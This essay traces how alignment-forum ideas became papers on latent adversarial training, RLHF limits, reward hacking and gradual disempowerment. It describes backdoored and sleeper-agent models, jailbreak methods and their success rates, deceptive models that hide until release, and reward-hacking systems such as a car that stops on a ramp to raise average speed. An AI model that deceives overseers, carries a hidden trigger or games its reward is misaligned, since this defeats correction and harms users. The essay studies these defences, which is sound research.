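Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote about this gap on the forums, arguing that good behaviour on average would not be enough because a single failure of a powerful system might do irreversible damage. Evan Hubinger, whom Christiano mentored at OpenAI, developed the argument in a post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Part of his argument is that if a model has behaved acceptably at all *N* steps of training, and every possible rate of misbehaviour was equally likely beforehand, the chance that it misbehaves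 at least once in *M* further steps is *M*/(*N* + *M* + 1). After a million training steps without misbehaviour, the chance of at least one bad act in the next million is about a half, even if the model's surroundings don't change.

The problem is harder if the model misbehaves only after a particular signal. Hubinger borrowed an example from Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. No adversary could write that input during training, but someone might publish the factors later. Christiano's remedy was to have the adversary only describe a dangerous situation, such as "an input that contains the factors", and have an overseer judge what the model would do in it. The overseer can't run the test, so it has to look inside the model. Hubinger concluded that the scheme depended on much better tools for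 doing so, and did not suggest altering a model's internal state.

Adam Jermyn suggested this in a June 2022 post called *Latent adversarial training*. Jermyn imagined a "Surgeon" that reaches into a neural network while it is running and changes its activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons pass to one another. Instead of factoring RSA-2048, the Surgeon only has to find the internal switch that the factors would flip. Training then teaches the network to behave well despite these changes. Jermyn wanted to keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, where it could write the bad output itself, and to limit how many activations it could change and by how much. Jermyn also thought the training had to begin early, because a model that had already learned to deceive could hide the switch.

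### Perturbing the hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, turned this into experiments. They split a network into a lower part *f*, which turns an input *x* into activations, and an upper part *g*, which turns activations into an output. *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct answer *y*. The training problem is

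min over θ of Σ max over δ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the activations and ε for the largest change allowed. The sum runs over the training examples, each with its own δ. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem, because one side minimises what the other maximises. In practice the computer alternates between the two:

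1. It runs an example through *f* to get the activations.
2. With the weights fixed, it looks for the δ that raises the loss most. It takes a small step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, pulls δ back if it has grown longer than ε, and repeats.
3. It adds δ to the activations, runs the result through *g*, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.
4. It moves on to new examples and finds a new δ for each.

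Ordinary adversarial training differs only in adding δ to the input *x*.

A toy network with two hidden neurons shows how the method can reach a failure that no training example triggers. Suppose the network refuses a harmful request when *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ is above zero, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are activations and the weights are *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −3. The second neuron stays at 0 unless the request contains a secret password, which sets it to 1. A normal harmful request gives *h*₁ = 2 and *h*₂ = 0, so the score is 2 and the network refuses. With the password, the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the network complies. Ordinary training can't fix this because the second neuron stays at 0 on every training example, so changing its weight doesn't affect the loss.

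With an attack of length 1, the adversary does the most damage by lowering *h*₁ by 0.32 and raising *h*₂ by 0.95, which brings the score down to 2 − √10, or about −1.16. The loss is now high, and the computer can reduce it by moving *w*₂ towards zero. Once *w*₂ is zero, the worst attack leaves a score of 1 and the password does nothing. An attack of length 3 would be too large, because the adversary could push the score below zero whatever the weights were, and the network would learn nothing useful.

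### The first experiments

Casper and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model against attacks on its internal activations would protect it from unexpected inputs, though they did not expect real attackers to have access to those activations. In each experiment, they first planted "backdoors", hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They then trained the model further on clean data in one of three ways: with attacks on the input, with attacks on a hidden layer, or with random changes to the hidden layer. Text cannot be changed by small amounts, so for language models the input attacks altered the numerical codes that represent words.

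The clearest gains came with images. The researchers planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, four triggered by a small patch and four by an ordinary object in the picture. They also tested it on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They compared the training methods by the trade-off each offered between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack. Training on hidden-layer attacks improved this trade-off 68 per cent more than training on input attacks did, both for the new attacks and for the patch backdoors, but only 1.5 per cent more for the backdoors triggered by ordinary objects. Training on input attacks made the classifier more vulnerable to many of the other kinds of attack.

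The gains on text were small, with an advantage of about 1 per cent on a classifier that looks for descriptions of people being injured. That task came from Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. Casper and colleagues also tried to remove eight backdoors from Llama 2, a chatbot model with 7 billion parameters. Hidden-layer attacks worked better with one training dataset and input attacks with another, although the backdoors were the same. In some runs, all three methods made a backdoor harder to remove.

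The results support a narrower claim than the title suggests. Training against internal attacks can fix some failures that nobody has found, but a developer who hasn't found a failure can't easily tell whether the training fixed it or strengthened it. The method was also hard to tune, because results depended on which layer the researchers attacked and they had no principled way to choose ε.

### Aiming at a known kind of harm

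Four months later, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted adversary in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The adversary in the first paper pushed the model away from the right answer in any direction, while this one pushed it towards a particular wrong answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. Training then pulled the model back towards a refusal. The method requires examples of the harmful behaviour developers want to prevent, but not of the inputs that would cause it. The researchers attacked several layers at once and altered only the activations for the user's request, not those for the answer.

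They first tried this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering requests it should refuse. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Attack | Original model | After refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Another AI model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
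| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Automated search for a trigger string (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Automated search for a trigger string (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of bad answers, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent. On Llama 2, it matched or beat R2D2, an older defence that trains on jailbreak text, on all but one measure. It needed about a thirty-sixth of R2D2's computing time.

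The hidden layers account for only part of the improvement. The last column shows the result of training against two kinds of attack together, one on the hidden layers and one on the numerical codes for words. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test training against the word-code attacks alone on Llama 3. On Llama 2, that training alone cut the success rate of attacks that supply the start of the answer from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent. Adding the hidden-layer attacks gave the best average result, but there was little left to gain. The automated grader also tended to count failed attacks as successful, so the true rates may be lower in every column.

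The case for hidden-layer attacks is stronger with backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models, each with one backdoor planted by other researchers. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without hidden-layer attacks, and used a separate model to score how safe its answers were. With the trigger "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, one of the models scored −6.95 before this training. Ordinary training raised the score to −1.27, and training with hidden-layer attacks raised it to 2.78, not far below the 3.92 it scored without the trigger. The method was less successful with "ILoveAppleJuice", where the final score was 0.00 with the trigger and 3.95 without. Knowledge scores mostly fell by less than a percentage point, though they fell by 2.3 points in one run with approximate triggers.

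The paper concludes that these results suggest "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Hubinger and colleagues had built sleeper agents, models designed to turn harmful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and these kept doing so after safety training. The paper's conclusion goes too far because the five test models were not Hubinger's, all the models in the paper had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers knew roughly what harmful behaviour to look for.

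The third set of experiments gives more reason for caution. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make a model forget dangerous biology. The model initially scored 62.5 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25. A standard unlearning method reduced its score to 37.4 per cent, and adding internal attacks reduced it to 26.9. They then retrained each model on the same two biology passages, up to 20 times. The score rose to 63.0 per cent for the model trained without internal attacks and 55.4 for the one trained with them. Across all the unlearning experiments, retraining recovered 74.7 per cent of the lost performance without internal attacks and 59.9 per cent with them, so most of the knowledge was still in the models. Sheshadri and colleagues had hoped the method would remove the mechanisms behind bad behaviour, and wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm"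 this.

Later researchers studied how the method changes the way a model encodes refusal in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). This addresses the mechanism more directly than counting jailbreaks does. But the paper's account of the first paper mentions only the gains against new attacks and backdoors, and omits the runs that strengthened a backdoor. Casper and Hadfield-Menell's group later used similar attacks as a test. Its 2025 paper *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* follows up a suggestion in both 2024 papers that developers could attack a model's internals to find out what it can still do.

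### How much of the forum idea survived

In the first paper, Casper and colleagues thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for "insightful posts on latent adversarial training" and list all three forum posts as references. They credit the technique to Swami Sankaranarayanan and other computer-vision researchers, who published it in 2018 as a defence against standard attacks on image classifiers that needed little computation. The forum posts supplied a reason to use it against failures that nobody has found yet, and Casper and colleagues ran experiments to test whether that works.

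The second paper came four months after the first. It cites the first paper but no longer cites any of the three posts, so anyone who started from its reference list would think the idea came entirely from machine learning. By the strict test, its link to the posts is only plausible, although Casper and Hadfield-Menell supervised it and plainly knew them.

The group's list labels both papers as preprints. Reviewers may still have seen them, since the list also labels a 2023 survey as a preprint even though a peer-reviewed journal published it.

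The experiments leave out a good part of the original worry. Hubinger wanted a guarantee that a model would never behave unacceptably, but the papers report only better average results. The experiments also drop Jermyn's limit on how many activations the adversary may change. At least for images, they drop the rule about staying away from the output too, as Casper and colleagues attacked a layer almost at the end of the network. Casper and colleagues also reversed Jermyn's timing by planting the backdoor first and training against it afterwards.

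The largest omission is deception. Hubinger and Jermyn were worried about a model that works out that it is in training and behaves well until it is released. A planted backdoor is similar in that it also triggers bad behaviour on a signal that testers don't have. But Jermyn's main fear was that a deceptive model would try to stay hidden, which a backdoor doesn't do. CHAI's off-switch game left out deception too. The two 2024 papers needed something researchers could build and measure, and nobody knew how to produce a scheming model on demand.

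### The survey of human feedback

The group's 2023 survey shows how much the different lineages had begun to work together, although it did not come from a forum idea. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 250 papers on the method that companies were using to make chatbots helpful and polite. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

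The survey sorts the difficulties by the step at which they arise:

- **Collecting feedback.** People make mistakes, disagree, and may prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a dull correct one.
- **Fitting the reward model.** A single score can't represent people who want different things, and a chatbot can exploit any errors in it.
- **Training the policy,** meaning the chatbot itself. Even with a perfect score to aim for, a model may learn habits that work in training and fail elsewhere.

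The survey also separates problems that better use of human feedback might solve from limitations that require another method. A company can pay careless raters more and check their work, but better pay won't help if no human can tell whether a long piece of code is safe. The survey therefore recommends adding other safeguards, and proposes that companies disclose how they train their models and let auditors check.

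The survey has 32 authors. Eight were at MIT, four at Berkeley, four at Cambridge, three at Harvard and three at ETH Zurich, and the rest were at other institutions, including Stanford and a French non-profit. The last four authors listed are professors: Anca Dragan, who had co-supervised Hadfield-Menell's doctorate; David Krueger, who trained at Mila and then ran a lab at Cambridge; Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford; and Hadfield-Menell. A survey is a fairly easy way to bring many people together, because each can write about what they already know. The author list is good evidence that people in these labs knew and trusted one another by 2023, but not that they worked in the same way.

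*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, published the survey in December 2023, and ICLR included it as a poster in 2025. Its authors had also announced it on the alignment forums. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, complained that the survey lacked several key citations, some of them to the commenter's own work, and the authors agreed to consider adding them. The forum provided extra reviewers after the paper was finished.

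### What came from Berkeley and what was new

Few of the group's papers are about CHAI's founding subject, machines that are unsure what people want. Only four of the 31 are mainly about learning from feedback. One of these, *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025), extends the CHAI model to goals that people state in conversation. The group has kept more of the habit of narrowing a large worry until it fits in a paper. The off-switch game and latent adversarial training both take one failure from a longer list and reduce it to something reviewers can check.

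The evidence, however, shifted from a theorem about an imaginary robot in the off-switch paper to experiments on real networks in the 2024 papers. Companies had released some of these networks to the public. The group also took up law and policy, with one paper in 2022 and four in 2025. It was more open about its debt to the forums, too. The first paper on latent adversarial training thanks forum writers by name, which the off-switch paper did not.

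The group also trained people who were not MIT students. None of the six core contributors to the second paper lists MIT as an affiliation. Five were in MATS, a programme outside the universities that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, and the sixth was in a similar programme called Astra. Casper and Hadfield-Menell advised them. All six learned to turn a forum idea into a paper much as a doctoral student would, but they would not appear in a record of doctoral supervision.

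Haupt, by contrast, appears in that record several times. Haupt (2025), *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, studied how companies design algorithms that tailor what each user sees, and their economic effects. Hadfield-Menell was one of four advisers, with Alessandro Bonatti, Eric Maskin and David Parkes, and half the committee were economists. Haupt then held a postdoctoral fellowship in economics and computer science at Stanford, according to Foresight Institute's *Andreas Haupt*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Andreas Alexander Haupt* lists fellowships at Schmidt Sciences, that lab and Harvard Kennedy School, and describes work on whether AI systems reflect people's differing preferences. That is an alignment question, but Haupt's methods come from economics, and nothing in the thesis topic suggests a connection to the forums.

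## David Krueger's labs at Cambridge and Mila

David Krueger, one of the four professors at the end of the 2023 survey's author list, came to alignment from outside Berkeley. He studied mathematics at Reed College and then took a master's and a doctorate at the University of Montreal, according to *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville as the people he worked with there. They specialised in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and none of them ran a safety group at the time.

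Krueger has told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures persuaded him in 2012 that deep learning might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He already feared that such a system could cause human extinction. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody had considered the question and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. This is a campaigner's recollection, years after the event. If it is roughly right, though, Krueger was worried about advanced AI before he trained in machine learning, and he can't have learned from his advisers how to get that worry past reviewers, as Hadfield-Menell could.

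Krueger interned with DeepMind's safety team in 2018, posted on the forums as "capybaralet", and wrote the 2020 report ARCHES with Andrew Critch. Mila's profile also lists him as a member of CHAI, at Berkeley, so there was some overlap between the Montreal and Berkeley groups.

In 2021 Krueger became an assistant professor at Cambridge, in the Computational and Biological Learning lab. His page there lists five interests, including reward modelling and reward gaming, and "elaborating and evaluating speculative concerns about more advanced future AI systems". The latter is close to a description of turning forum posts into papers. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, he uses the forums' vocabulary freely. He asks, for instance, whether large models might develop goals of their own through "mesa-optimization", the forum term for a trained system itself becoming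 an optimiser.

### The case for a university post

Krueger explained the move in *AI x-risk reduction*, a forum post from early 2021. Many people who worried about extinction from AI thought industry was a better place to work than academia, because companies had more resources and would probably build the most advanced systems. He called these good reasons but "far from definitive", and gave three reasons for choosing academia.

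Krueger's first reason for preferring academia to industry was mentoring. He guessed that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three. He also thought the job suited him, since he disliked coding, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and did not want a boss. Finally, he thought a professor could speak more freely, because technology companies discourage many kinds of outspoken advocacy and would not support rules that threatened their business. He expected that radical changes in governance, and political activism, would probably be necessary.

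Krueger conceded that working at a university made less sense if very powerful AI was close. He thought academia began to look clearly better if such AI was at least five to ten years away. When a commenter asked how good the university had to be, he put the cut-off somewhere between the world's top 50 and top 100.

Krueger described the benefit of mentoring as exponential growth. A professor who trains ten researchers every five years adds them at a steady rate, and the growth becomes exponential only if some of them train others in turn. If one in ten becomes an equally productive professor, the number of such professors doubles every five years. Mentoring in industry can also grow exponentially. If a company researcher trained three people every five years and all of them became mentors at the same rate, the number of mentors would quadruple every five years. Professors would match that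 only if three in ten of their trainees became professors.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, disagreed in the comments on other grounds. He expected good research to grow the field more than direct mentoring would, because research gives newcomers problems to work on, and partly because people can get mentoring from an ordinary doctoral programme. He also thought that early research mattered more than later research, and that he would do better and faster work in industry. He found Krueger's argument about advocacy the most persuasive. Shah's point about ordinary programmes affects the estimate most directly, because a professor who trains ten people adds fewer than ten to the field if some would have joined anyway.

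Another commenter argued that nearly all the important recent research on language had come from companies with large computers, so a professor's own work in the area might count for little and the students would leave for industry. Krueger suggested partnering with companies or lobbying for government money, and said he was more optimistic than most people about toy problems.

### What became of the estimate

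A funder awarded the new lab $200,000 for computing in February 2021, for similar reasons. It wrote in its notice, *David Krueger*, that a professor directing a safety lab could lead to a steady supply of new researchers.

The estimate is due for a check in 2026, five years after the start at Cambridge. Lauro Langosco, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Usman Anwar were doctoral students in the Cambridge group. Others had shorter stays. Bush worked with Anwar as a research assistant in the lab and went on to a doctorate at Oxford. The ERA Fellowship, a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, lists two interns at the lab in *Our Fellows*, including Karim Abdel Sadek, who was a master's student in Amsterdam.

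That makes six people, and the group had other members, so a total of ten is plausible if it includes assistants and interns, but seems high if it counts only finished doctorates.

No former student of Krueger's is known to lead a university lab. It is unclear what posts Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Anwar hold now, and someone who began a doctorate in 2021 would hardly have had time to become a professor. But people can train others without being professors. Anwar was still a doctoral student when ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* listed him as a mentor. Counting only professors would leave out this kind of training, as it leaves out the MATS participants whom Casper and Hadfield-Menell advised.

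In 2023 Krueger spent about six months helping to set up the British government's AI safety body, which began as the Frontier AI Taskforce and is now the AI Security Institute. CIFAR calls him a former research director there, but the government's reports do not. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) gives that title to Yarin Gal of Oxford and describes Krueger as working with the Taskforce while it planned its research. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) names three other people as research directors and thanks Krueger for his early help as he returns to "academia and advocacy". Krueger may have held the title between the two reports.

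Krueger left Cambridge in 2024 for the University of Montreal and Mila, where he holds a CIFAR chair. His Mila profile lists one current doctoral student, whose principal supervisor is someone else, and one collaborating researcher. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. He went on leave from the university for 2026 and stopped accepting new students. Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI, Expert Urges Governments* (2026) still gave his university title that August.

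So Krueger has largely paused his mentoring in favor of advocacy, the reason Shah found most convincing. In *AI is not inevitable*, his announcement of Evitable, he proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger has called many of the British institute's methods "silly". Krueger told the Canadian committee that interpretability, testing and alignment were all technically inadequate, and that no amount of investment was likely to give people control of superintelligent AI in the foreseeable future. His old lab worked on some of these methods and also produced a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

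### Defining reward hacking

The group's work on reward hacking shows how it handled a speculative concern. Designers usually can't write down everything they want, so they train a system on a proxy for the true reward function. Reward hacking occurs when the system does well on the proxy but badly on the real task, as sometimes happens. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course.

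*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) examines when a proxy could lead to worse behaviour. Joar Skalse was at Oxford, Nikolaus Howe at Mila, and Krasheninnikov and Krueger at Cambridge. CIFAR lists the paper with "Gaming" in place of "Hacking" in the title.

A policy, written π, is a rule that tells the system what to do in each situation. *J*₁(π) is the total reward the policy can expect under the first reward function, and *J*₂(π) is the total under the second. Two reward functions are *hackable* if the system could choose policies π and π′ such that

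*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

A pair of scores is *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and *unhackable* if no such change exists. A change that leaves either score the same does not count as hacking. Whether a pair is hackable depends largely on which policies are available.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward function assigns points to each room.

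| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The forgotten kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone (true value 1) to the other two rooms (true value 2) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen alone (3) |

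In this house, the proxy can therefore safely leave things out as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it includes. The last two rows differ by only one point for the kitchen, so a designer who had to guess the values could easily misjudge whether an omission is safe.

### What happens when the robot can toss a coin

In the table, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Many learning systems instead use stochastic policies, which choose partly at random. Allowing such policies makes the table's safe proxies unsafe.

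In the first row, a robot that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing scores an average of 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 on the true reward and 2 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33 on the proxy. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy score and halves the true reward.

The same trick works for nearly any pair of reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues used it to prove the simplest version of their theorem. If the pair is unhackable, some policy is best on both scores and some policy is worst on both. The robot can play the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. Any other policy matches one point on this scale under the true reward and a possibly different point under the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen is at 1/3 on the true reward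 and at 0 on the proxy. Whenever the two points differ, a gamble with λ between them, such as 1/6 here, beats the policy on one score and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore put every policy at the same point as the true reward does, so it ranks all policies the same way and is not a simplification.

This proof assumes a robot that makes one random choice at the start and sticks to it. Skalse and colleagues extended the theorem to policies that make a new random choice at every step. A policy's expected total is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there, with later occasions counting for less. If the robot can adjust those frequencies slightly in every direction, and the two reward functions rank policies differently, some small adjustment will raise one total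 and lower the other. The only exception is a reward function that gives every policy the same score, which is useless for training. The paper's abstract mentions only this exception, but the theorem also allows two functions that rank all policies identically.

Ruling out policies with low proxy scores does not help. Suppose the robot considers only policies within 0.1 of the best possible proxy score, which is 2 in the first row. It could clean all three rooms but skip the attic one time in twenty, for a proxy score of 1.95 and a true score of 2.95. Or it could clean the attic and bedroom every time but never the kitchen, for a score of 2 on both. The second policy has a higher proxy score but a lower true score.

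If the robot has a finite list of policies, however, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without scoring them all the same. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some preference. Suppose the kitchen's reward falls from 1 towards −1. While it is positive, the robot correctly prefers cleaning the kitchen to doing nothing, and once it is negative, the robot prefers doing nothing. At exactly 0, the two tie, and unhackability allows ties. This is the proxy in the first row. With a finite list, such a tie always comes before the first reversal, but with a continuous range of policies, some pair has already reversed by then.

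### How strong the result is

The theorem is general but gives little indication of danger. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans, and the proxy differs only in giving 0.99 for the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 1 on the true reward and 0.99 on the proxy. One that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.995, averages 0.995 on both. The pair is hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but the loss is only 0.005, and a robot that fully maximised this proxy would clean the whole house.

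Skalse and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring small losses or weighting each mistake by how likely training is to reach it. They also point out that the definition treats raising the true reward while lowering the proxy the same as the reverse. A dishwashing robot could in theory do the former by solving climate change, but there is no need to worry that it will discover this while learning to wash dishes. They write that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and cite an experimental paper by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

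The paper's discussion section goes further than its theorem, claiming that reward functions learned from people are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem does imply that they are hackable, at least in the environments it covers. But concluding that they can't be safely optimized also requires knowing how much harm the hacking would do, which the theorem doesn't show. The paper's practical advice is more modest. It suggests using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before releasing it.

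The result does improve on earlier theory. Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which Skalse and colleagues discuss, had shown that a proxy with missing features can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, but only under economic assumptions such as diminishing returns. The 2022 theorem doesn't need those assumptions, though its conclusion is weaker. The work also supports Krueger's optimism about toy problems, since neither the definition nor the proofs required a company's computers.

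### Goodhart's law on the forums

Forum writers usually called this problem Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. Skalse and colleagues attribute it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. They also cite a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which expanded an earlier forum post by Garrabrant and lists four mechanisms behind the law. Roughly, these are picking the highest scores from a noisy measure, pushing a measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal, changing a measure that does not cause the goal, and giving other people a reason to game the measure.

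The link to the forums is plausible by the strict test. An earlier post exists, and the authors knew the published work that grew out of it, but they did not cite the post and Garrabrant was not a co-author. They do cite one Alignment Forum post, by Christiano, on whether a reward function should describe a narrow task or human values in general, but it is relevant to their discussion section, not to the definition. The basic observation came from economics in any case.

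The definition establishes that two scores can diverge, but it includes none of the four mechanisms that explain why. It also has no term for how hard a system is optimising. Alignment researchers worry about Goodhart's law largely because a proxy can work well under light optimisation and fail under heavy optimisation. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this pattern in a figure where the true reward rises at first and then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. But their definition compares only two policies at a time, so it treats a harmless slip early in training the same as a collapse at the end.

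The 2022 paper's definition of reward hacking leaves out the causes, which matter to anyone trying to fix a system. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which cites the 2022 paper, separates cases where the reward itself is wrong from cases where the system exploits a bug in its environment. Designers fix a wrong reward by changing it and a bug by repairing the environment. The 2022 definition doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both the proxy rises while the true reward falls. *AI Finds A Way* defines reward hacking in words instead of formally, as an effective but unintended way to get reward.

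### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger's later work moved away from theorems. He wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with Casper and Hadfield-Menell. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he wrote with Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes a purely conceptual argument, and ICML published a version of it as a position paper. Krueger is fifth of the six authors, and the two lead authors were at Charles University in Prague and an organisation called Telic Research, so the paper is better evidence of his interests than of how his lab worked.

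The argument is that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. People influence economies, governments and cultures on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their labour. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent. For example, a shop sells people coffee because they can pay for it, and they can pay for it because others pay for their work.

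If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose to competitors that replace them. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and people have less influence over what it produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked, people could end up comfortable but with little power to decide anything or, in a worse outcome, unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

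Kulveit and colleagues argue that checks and balances may not protect people, because influence between the economy, government and public opinion can work against people as easily as for them. Governments can regulate an economy that stops serving people, and public opinion can turn on a government that stops listening, but tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes. Using one system to correct another can also just move the problem. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people become more dependent on a government that depends less on them. The pressure to replace people with AI also applies inside each system, so none of them can be relied on to correct the rest.

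The reply explains how checks could fail but not how likely that is. Tobacco is also an awkward example, because governments did eventually tax and restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues could correctly answer that those governments still needed their citizens, but then no historical case can settle the matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power.

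The paper cites the forum and blog posts that anticipated it. In his 2019 post *What failure looks like*, Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning makes society better at getting "what we can measure", which is Goodhart's law applied to a whole civilisation. In a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined automated companies trading only with one another. The closest match is a 2024 LessWrong post by Critch, Krueger's co-author on ARCHES. Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

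The paper's link to the forums is therefore documented, but it does not convert a forum idea into a formal model or an experiment. Kulveit and colleagues added culture and the state to an argument that had mostly been about industry, and supported it with work from economics and political science. They quote Critch's probabilities and dates in their review of earlier work, but their own summary refers only to a "substantial risk". They also propose measures that others could use to test the argument, including AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

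## Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley

Jacob Steinhardt also runs a lab at Berkeley, but trained at Stanford rather than at CHAI. According to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*, a profile on a Singapore government conference site, Steinhardt studied at MIT, earned a doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang and worked at OpenAI. The profile lists Steinhardt as an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* says assistant professor, which is probably out of date.

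The lab therefore belongs to a different academic lineage from Hadfield-Menell's, though the people overlap. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 publications, including a 2025 paper with Liang and two from that year with Anca Dragan, who co-supervised Hadfield-Menell.

While still a student, Steinhardt helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls it the field's foundational research roadmap and names no other author, but the paper had six authors, including Paul Christiano. It described five practical problems, including reward hacking and how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. Two of the group's papers from 2022 address reward hacking and a harder version of the supervision problem.

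### Reward hacking in more capable systems

*Concrete Problems* predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (ICLR 2022), the experimental paper that Skalse and colleagues cited.

The experiments used four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the video game Riverraid. For each one, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and one or more faulty proxies. They trained systems on a proxy and scored them on the true reward. They also varied how capable the systems were, for instance by using larger networks or training them for longer. The proxies had three kinds of fault, which are easiest to see in the traffic example:

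- **Misweighting.** The proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too little weight on hard acceleration, which raises emissions.
- **Ontology.** The proxy measures the same concept in another way, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- **Scope.** The proxy covers only part of the area that matters, such as the highways but not the side streets.

In some cases the harm appeared suddenly as networks grew larger. One system drove a car that had to join a busy highway, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and all ten will slow to 15 if the new car merges. If it stops on the ramp forever, the average is higher, at (9 × 20 + 0)/10 = 18, but the car never completes its trip. Small networks merged, while larger ones learned to stop. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition,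 and a developer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning of it.

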